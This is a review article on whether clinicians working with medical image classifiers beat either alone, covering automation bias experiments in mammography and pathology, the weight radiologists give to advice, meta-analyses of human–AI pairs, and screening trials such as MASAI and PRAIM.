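A better program also makes it harder for the person to add anything. On the bleeding videos, cases where only the program was right were 2.1 times as common as cases where only the clinician was right. To beat the program, the clinicians needed to be at least 2.1 times as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong, but they were only 1.3 times as likely. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions were 2.7 times as likely, which would have been enough in any of the four failures.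 The clinicians who judged ulcerative colitis were only 1.2 times as likely, but they succeeded because they were already better than the program.

In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians changed 16 correct answers that the program had also given, and corrected only 10 errors that it had also made. Their gains on cases where they had disagreed with the program more than made up for this loss. But the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its gain of nine percentage points could depend on a few unusual X-rays.

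Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used a simulated program. In the two that used real programs, for colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, clinicians settled 69% and 86% of disagreements correctly, compared with 49% to 58% in the other five. A real program's errors may come with clues in the image that simulated errors lack, but two studies are too few to establish this.

### Following wrong advice

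Pattern 100, in which a person gives up a right answer for the program's wrong one, is automation bias. Experiments on mammograms show that it can affect even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The team made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

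| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of the 40 mammograms, about the same as the suggestions, which were right on 70%. The inexperienced radiologists would be right on about 62%, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean needless further tests.

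The comparison uses different mammograms, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the same 60 cases twice, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial program. The team chose many cases that the program got wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something suspicious.

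When the readers used the program, their median sensitivity on the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer places per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. On the program's false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The low scores attached to many marks may explain this improvement. The program marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged it unaided, but only two did with the program. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. Or they may have recalled fewer women in general the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The aided reading always came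 second, so the experiment can't rule this out.

According to AuntMinnie, the researchers advise makers to set their programs to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. That would usually mean more marks, and readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

Marks can also help by affecting attention. In an experiment that Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study*, radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without a program. With it, they looked at the lesions for longer, and their AUC was 4% higher.

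Automation bias is less severe when researchers don't fill the test with the program's errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 microscope images were tumour cells. They did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with a program's estimate. The program improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone followed the program's wrong estimate. A review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

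When an answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the program's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which family doctors gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. The researchers analyzed their own data with a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one.

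Moving toward the program's answer can be reasonable, though the researchers call it an anchoring bias. Two estimates deserve equal weight when they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, and a more accurate estimate deserves more. The effect of time pressure is more worrying. Experts who had to hurry relied more on the program. They didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their answers were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the program less.

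Whether a pair succeeds depends on more than the amount of automation bias. In the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues compiled, the endoscopists judging colorectal lesions had the most automation bias, giving up 36% of their right answers when the program disagreed. The knee radiologists gave up only 9%. The endoscopists still achieved complementarity because they accepted right advice far more often than the knee radiologists, who ignored nearly all advice, right or wrong.

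### Underusing good advice

The largest experiment on this problem found that radiologists gave a program's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the program's probabilities, or both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

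The program had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have had an AUC of 0.88. In practice, seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

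This average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The radiologists improved when the program predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise a probability. If q is the radiologist's probability before seeing the program's score s, and p is the probability afterwards, then

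$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{\Pr(s \mid \text{present})}{\Pr(s \mid \text{absent})} + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first term on the right is the program's evidence, and the second is the radiologist's own opinion. An ideal reasoner would set b and d to 1 and count only the program's evidence that their own reading had not already covered. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were entirely new.

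The model also revealed that the radiologists treated the program's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake explains why good advice made some judgements worse. Giving the advice too little weight can't explain it, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the ideal answer.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts the chance at 40% for one patient, and the program gives 30%. The program's estimate is lower than the radiologist's, so it is hardly a reason for more alarm. But a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will notice that 30% is three times the usual rate and become more suspicious. With the fitted weights, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to about 50%. In the experiment, radiologists' estimates also rose on average when the program gave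 a probability between 20% and 60%.

The model also identifies where the gains and losses came from. In 22.5% of assessments, it predicted that a radiologist who ignored the shared evidence would move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' average error rose by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1%, it predicted an improvement, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, radiologists could move in the right direction but too far, and the error rose by 0.032, so the changes nearly cancel overall.

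The specialists who set the reference standard also worked from the X-ray and the history, so "accurate" here means agreeing with their judgment rather than with a biopsy. The main results held when the team kept only the cases where the specialists were clearly decided.

These findings are consistent with the mammography experiments, because a person can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong. All seven of Campagner and colleagues' studies contain both kinds of error. The advice was also presented differently. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a single category after ten correct examples, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities after 50 examples of the program's output.

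### Tuning the program to the person

Because people are better at spotting some errors than others, a program can become more useful by making a different mix of errors, even if it makes as many. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in vessels of a mouse's brain. The players judged 40 videos alone and later 40 with advice from a simulated program. Half the videos showed a stalled vessel. Every version of the program was right on 75% of the videos, but the versions differed in their sensitivity to stalls.

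Alone, the players were right on 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. The table shows the results for the 33 players of middling skill:

| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Players alone | Players with advice | Players who beat the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 95% | 68% | 72% | 5 of 13 |
| Few missed stalls | 95% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 6 of 8 |

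The program that missed few stalls made up for the players' weakness. When it reported a flowing vessel, it was right 11 times out of 12, so players could safely accept that answer. Most of its errors were flowing vessels that it labelled as stalled, and players were good at recognising flowing vessels. Across all skill levels, players accepted 32% of this program's wrong answers, compared with 52% for the program that raised few false alarms.

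Most players didn't notice how the program had been tuned. When asked which errors it made more often, 62% said it made both kinds equally often, whichever version they had used. So the tuning seems to work without players having to understand it.

Skill mattered more than tuning for the other players. With advice, the 16 weakest improved from 51% to 67%, still below the program, and accepted 64% of its wrong answers. The nine strongest scored 88% with or without advice and accepted 20% of the wrong answers.

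The evidence for tuning is weak. The three versions of the program did not differ significantly across all 58 players, and only eight players of middling skill used the one that missed few stalls. The even mix of flowing and stalled vessels in the videos also made that version look more accurate than it would be in the ordinary game, where about four vessels in five are flowing. With the ordinary mix, its accuracy would fall to 63%, while that of the version with few false alarms would rise to 87%. In breast screening, where almost everyone is healthy, a specificity of 55% would produce far too many false alarms to check.

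### Changing how the advice appears

A change to the display helps a person and a classifier beat the classifier alone only if it makes the person better at telling right advice from wrong. Making people trust all advice more, or less, reduces one kind of error but increases another.

The most common proposal is to ask people to judge before they see the machine's answer. Campagner and colleagues recommend this to keep people thinking, but all seven of their studies worked this way, and four failed. Radiologists also read each case before seeing the prediction in one of Agarwal and colleagues' three designs, and advice brought no average gain across the designs. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would reduce automation bias but make them more likely to reject good advice. The clearest benefit is a record of the clinician's own answer, which lets the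 clinic count the eight patterns once it learns the diagnoses.

Another proposal, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) attributes to Dratsch, is to show how uncertain the program is by displaying a probability with each output. Agarwal and colleagues did that, and the predictions that made radiologists worse were the uncertain ones. Taib and colleagues' readers also saw scores, yet they missed many more of the cancers that the program had missed. Readers can't tell from a missing mark whether the breast is healthy or the program has overlooked a tumour.

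In Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), people did much better when they could see how uncertain the program was. The team asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories. On three-quarters of the photographs, they saw a grid of the categories, shaded green according to the probability the program gave each one. A single dark square meant the program was confident, and several pale squares meant its probability was spread over several categories. People improved even with a program less accurate than they were, and came close to the either-right ceiling, which is the share of photographs that either the person or the program would get right working alone.

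The shading may have helped people in a way that a single answer could not. Someone who sees only a grey blur may recognise a truck once "truck" appears among the likely categories. But the experiment had no version with a single answer for comparison. The participants also knew these everyday objects well, rated their own confidence, and learned the correct answer after every photograph. Any of these could explain their success.

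A program can also hide its uncertain answers. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, in which the program reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Advice helped under the same conditions in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that, for one common finding, radiologists should read only about half of the cases, and most of those without seeing the program's prediction, even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful.

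A program can offer a list of possible labels instead of one answer. Campagner and colleagues cite work that builds such lists by conformal prediction. Developers use images with known labels to find the score cutoff at which the list includes the true label, say, 95% of the time. The program then lists every label that scores above that cutoff, so harder images get longer lists.

If people must choose from the list, their accuracy is 95% multiplied by how often they pick the true label when it is there. To beat a program that is right on 85% of images, they must pick the true label more than about 89.5% of the time when it is listed. The list can make this easier by removing tempting wrong labels, but it also prevents them from correcting the program on the 5% of images where the true label is missing. A list adds little for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, because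 it contains either one label, which is ordinary advice, or both, which leaves the decision to the person.

Explaining the program's reasons helps people judge its answer only if the explanation is less convincing when the answer is wrong. Campagner and colleagues cite several papers warning that explanations make people defer more because they are persuasive, and Inkpen and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations led people who knew the task well to follow the machine too readily. Campagner and colleagues would rather have the program show how reliable it is on this kind of image, or suggest another diagnosis to consider.

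People may also use advice better if they know how good the program is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. In the blood-vessel experiment, 16 of the 30 players who improved and answered the survey rated the program above themselves, compared with one of the 11 who got worse. Six players of middling skill said they had ignored the program, and four of them did worse than they had alone.

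## How often does the pair win in practice?

In experiments, people with a machine's help do better on average than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Hospital results look more encouraging, especially in breast screening, where radiologists working with a program have found more cancers than radiologists without one. But most hospital studies don't measure the program alone, so they can show that it improves doctors' results or saves them work, but not that the pair beats both the doctor and the program alone.

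### The average of 370 comparisons

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included an experiment only if it had measured the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. Many experiments tested several tasks or versions of a program, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To put the results on one scale, the team used Hedges' g, which is roughly

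$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of the pair} - \text{average of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation among participants}}$$

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. The baseline is either the person alone or whichever of the two did better on average. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that the pair scored 5 points above the baseline. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the same g means a gain of 1 point, so a large g can be a small improvement in practice.

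| | Comparisons | Pair against the person alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Images | 164 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Text | 96 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Numbers | 24 | 0.84 | −1.08 |

The overall shortfall of 0.23 is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pair still beat the better party in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons in which people made decisions and researchers scored their accuracy. Almost all the variation in results came from real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular pair will perform.

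Pairs did well when the person was better than the machine and badly when the machine was better. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. When the person is better, beating the person means beating both, so the two results in that row are the same. People gained more from a better machine (0.73 standard deviations) than from a worse one (0.39), but the better machine was also harder to beat, and pairs fell 0.53 short of it. As a rough estimate, the better machines started 1.26 standard deviations (0.73 + 0.53) ahead of the people, and their help closed a little under 60% of that gap. In the prostate study, the program's help closed about half.

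Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The pooled results can't separate the two explanations. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the average mostly reflects systems where the machine advises a person and is weak evidence about combination rules or deferral.

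The average also depends on which pairs researchers chose to test. The machine was stronger than the person in two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in only half, the average shortfall would be about 0.07 instead of 0.23. If classifiers keep improving faster than people do, the machine will be stronger more often, and the average shortfall will grow even if people use advice as well as they do now.

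### Why images look better than other tasks

For images, the pair did about as well as the better of the person and the machine alone (g = 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.36), which is a better result than for text or numbers. Image pairs beat the machine alone by 0.69 on average, whereas pairs working with numbers fell short of it by 1.05. The machines in the image experiments were therefore probably weaker relative to the participants, which would make it easier for the pair to beat both. The image experiments range from bird photographs to medical scans, so their average isn't an estimate for radiologists.

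The pair's average against the better party rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of progress, but later experiments seem to have used machines that were easier to beat, rather than better ways of working with them. People gained about as much from help in 2022 (0.58) as in 2020 (0.64), while the pair's result against the machine alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82.

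Showing the machine's confidence or explaining its answers made no significant difference to whether the pair won. Dividing the work in advance looked more promising, but only three experiments tried it. Their four comparisons showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better party alone, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

Dividing the work helps only if each party gets the part it does better. One of the three studies, by Hemmer and colleagues, used a form of deferral on images. The program estimated how confident a person would be about each image, classified those on which it was more confident, and gave the rest to the person. The pair was right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for the person alone and 75% for the program alone. In another of the three, people edited machine-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, below the 5.8 for summaries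 that people wrote alone.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

In their October 2026 analysis of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, Vaccaro and colleagues drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall dropped to 0.20 but remained clear.

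Compared with both the person alone and the better of the two parties, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This agrees with the tentative evidence from the three earlier experiments. However, the team tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The analysis excluded simple classifiers and predictive models, and would leave out a program that only scores mammograms for cancer, so it bears on image classifiers only indirectly. Its use of AI agents is another source of error. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI model from a different developer also checked samples of 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of the decisions about full papers.

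### Do the experiments give people a chance to learn?

People can learn when to trust a machine if they find out the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the earlier meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn this way. They recorded how each experiment worked in the 74 papers behind the 370 comparisons. The typical participant did 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without learning the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on the correct answer, though these supplied 98 of the comparisons.

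The table shows the average g against the better party, estimated with a statistical model that also allows for publication bias:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Experiments in which the machine explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Across all experiments, the evidence for a benefit from feedback is weak. The results were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. The evidence is much stronger among experiments with explanations, where the results were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered. This would make sense if people can use explanations only once they have learned which ones go with right answers.

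The evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or more suitable machines. The team adjusted for twelve other features, one at a time, and the direction of the results didn't change, but this can't rule out the influence of unrecorded features. The result for feedback combined with explanations also rests on only 24 comparisons. Their average of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so even these pairs may have no real advantage over the better party working alone.

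In the three datasets that recorded each participant's answers in order, people learned to follow a better machine only when the task gave them useful signals about who was right. Following a better machine more often brings the pair's performance closer to the machine's but isn't enough to beat it.

Radiologists get slow and incomplete feedback. When they recall a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the false alarm within weeks, but a missed tumour may not surface until the next screening, about two years later, and the radiologist may never hear of it. A clinic could provide better feedback by having its radiologists practise on old cases with known outcomes.

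All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments. In a clinic, radiologists see few cancers among many healthy people, and they know their decisions matter.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence from practice is MASAI, a trial in four Swedish cities that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

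*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

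| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence of augmentation and saved work, but it can't establish complementarity because no group of women was screened by the program alone.

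The final results rule out a large increase in missed cancers from relying on a single reading. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the program, though the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The team had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the program passed narrowly. Its group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48).

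The program's group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so many of the control group's tumours were probably still undetected at the end. The next screening may find some of them, and for those the program's benefit was earlier treatment. Others may grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, or not yet invasive. The in situ cancers are more likely to be harmless, but about half of the extra ones were high grade, the kind most likely to become invasive.

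The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the sorting, because the program did both. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram scored 10 may also search it more carefully. The sorting was fairly good at picking out visible cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of the interval cancers. A single radiologist would therefore have read more than half of the mammograms from women with interval cancers.

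The trial's size also mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The program's group had 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### A trial that also tested the program alone

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did measure the program alone. Two radiologists and a program read each mammogram, so the researchers could compare combinations on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, the program with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the program alone found 2% fewer. The pair therefore found about 6% more cancers than the program alone.

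This comes closer to complementarity than MASAI does. The program with one radiologist also recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did, so it did better on both measures. But without a count of the extra false alarms, the extra cancers it found don't show that it beat the program alone.

The same review describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with a program's help and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The review pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and finds an average increase of 13% in cancers found, but it advises against using the figure because the program replaced a radiologist in one study, sorted the mammograms in another and advised a single reader in the third.

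### Germany's screening programme

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The study's AI program tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the program then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara, which makes the program.

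Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the program. The study counted a woman in the program's group if at least one of her two readers used it. Letting radiologists choose caused a problem, because some used the program's software for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of readings that radiologists did about equally often with and without the program.

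| Per 1,000 women | With the program | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Several other correction methods gave similar results, but a study that depends this much on statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the result is close to MASAI's, which makes it more believable.

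The alert counts provide a partial check. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Further discussion led to 541 recalls, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the program's group, not far from the corrected gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% found a cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls overall.

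The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the program's group that it had tagged as normal. To find them, they recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer, compared with about 6 for each cancer on the other mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the program's group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group, instead of 17.6%, with 15% fewer recalls and less than half the reading. Leaving those mammograms unread would be a form of deferral. The calculation counts only cancers that the radiologists found, and any that both they and the program missed will appear only in later follow-up.

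PRAIM is evidence of augmentation, since two radiologists with the program found more cancers than two without it, but the study had no program-only group. It also doesn't establish that radiologists saved time. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert, but normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, and the team couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

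A larger share of the extra cancers were in situ in PRAIM than in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it is harder to tell how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women who received them.

### Brain aneurysms that only one of them found

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, which can burst and cause bleeding in the brain. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a test of a commercial program for detecting aneurysms on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Radiologists read the scans as usual without seeing the program's results, and the researchers compared their readings with those results.

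The program had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the radiologists 71.8%. When the program reported an aneurysm, it was right 78.2% of the time, while the radiologists were right 92.7% of the time. The program found 55 cases that the radiologists had not reported, 39% more than the radiologists found alone. From these figures, we can work out the rest:

| Scans with an aneurysm | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist did not |
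|---|---|---|
| Program flagged it | 110 | 55 |
| Program did not | 30 | not counted |

These counts match the published percentages only if the total is 195, which is the number of aneurysms that at least one of them found. The study therefore seems to have left out aneurysms that neither found, so both sensitivities are probably too high.

The figures also imply 46 false alarms by the program and 11 by the radiologists. If the hospital had acted whenever either reported an aneurysm, it would have missed none of the 195 and had at most 57 false alarms. On paper, the pair would therefore have made fewer errors than either alone, since the radiologists made 66 (55 misses and 11 false alarms) and the program made 76 (30 misses and 46 false alarms). Aneurysms that both missed would add the same number to all three totals.

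The study shows that the program and the radiologists made usefully different errors, but no radiologist in it worked with the program, so it didn't test whether a pair could take advantage of those differences. A hospital would probably ask a radiologist to check the roughly 100 scans that only the program had flagged. About half of these scans showed real aneurysms, whereas the old mammography programs' marks were right much less often. But a radiologist who had overlooked an aneurysm once might also dismiss the program's warning about it.

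### Fractures that radiologists could have checked

Radiologists at an emergency department in Budapest who could use a fracture-detection program did no better than the program alone. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared two periods there. In November 2023, radiologists read X-rays without the program, and the team later ran it on the same images. In February 2024, radiologists could look at the program's results whenever they wished. Another radiologist, who specialized in bones and joints, decided which X-rays showed a fracture.

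| Accuracy | Program alone | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| November, per fracture | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| February, per fracture | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| November, per patient | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| February, per patient | 96.5% | 96.5% |

In February, the program found 93.5% of the fractures. The radiologists, who had optional help, found 90.0% but had fewer false alarms. Per patient, the two were equally accurate, so the radiologists with help did not achieve complementarity.

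There is little evidence of augmentation either. The radiologists' accuracy per fracture rose by one percentage point between the two periods, but the program's own accuracy rose by more than three. The more likely explanation for the program's rise is that the February patients had fractures that were easier for it to recognise. Gurabi and colleagues interpret the rise as the program improving once it was part of the routine, but letting radiologists see its output could not have changed what it detected. The radiologists may have benefited from easier cases too. They went from 1.7 points ahead of the program to 0.7 points behind it, though differences this small could be due to chance.

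The November figures show that a pair could have done better. The program found 63 fractures that the radiologists missed, and missed 71 that they found. Both missed only 5 of the 621 fractures. If the hospital had counted an X-ray as positive whenever either reported a fracture, the pair would have been right in about 95% of cases or slightly more, compared with 92.4% for the radiologists and 90.7% for the program. As in the aneurysm study, the count probably leaves out fractures that everyone overlooked, because the specialist worked from the same X-rays.

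In February, the radiologists could see the program's findings but still failed to report 57 fractures that it had flagged, about a tenth of the total. Nobody recorded when they looked at its results, so they may have seen the marks and rejected them, as clinicians often did in the experiments on reliance, or never opened the results. Better training in judging the program's answers would help only if they had seen the marks.

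Gurabi and colleagues propose testing a system that requires radiologists to respond to the program's suggestions. They also discuss using the program as an independent second reader that alerts radiologists only after they reach a first conclusion. PRAIM's alerts worked this way. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts but could not miss one by forgetting to check.

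## How should the pair be tested?

Most of the hospital studies could not establish complementarity because they did not measure the classifier alone. Researchers should have the person, the classifier and the pair judge the same images, and score all three against a reference standard that depends on none of them. They should fix any rule for combining the judgements or dividing the work before the test starts, using other images. They should then compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone.

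### Using the same images

Small gains are easier to detect when the person, the classifier and the pair are all tested on the same images. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 870 of 1,000 images. A person who overrules it on 60 of them, correctly 40 times and wrongly 20, raises the total to 890. Only those 60 images affect the comparison, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2 percentage points runs from 0.5 to 3.5. If the pair and the classifier had judged different sets of 1,000 images, one set might have been easier, and the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8.

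A small study may not show whether the person or the classifier is better alone, so researchers can require the pair to clearly beat each of them. The plan for FRACT-AI, a study of fracture detection described in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, allows both comparisons because it measures clinicians alone, the program alone, and clinicians with the program. Ferrario and colleagues warn that an overall gain can still hide a loss for some patients, so a breast study might also report results separately for women with dense breasts.

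### Many readers and many images

One radiologist's results are a poor guide to how others will do, so researchers often run a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers judge many images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a fully crossed version, in which every reader judges every image, and a split-plot version, in which each group of readers judges its own share. Readers see the images in random order and often wait at least a month before judging the same image again, so that they are less likely to remember it.

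The analysis has to allow for luck in the choice of both readers and images. The program may happen to suit these readers, or these images may happen to suit the program. If R readers judge C images with and without help, the standard error of their average gain is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

Here σ_R is how much the gain varies between readers, σ_C is how much it varies between images, and σ_E is the remaining variation between single readings.

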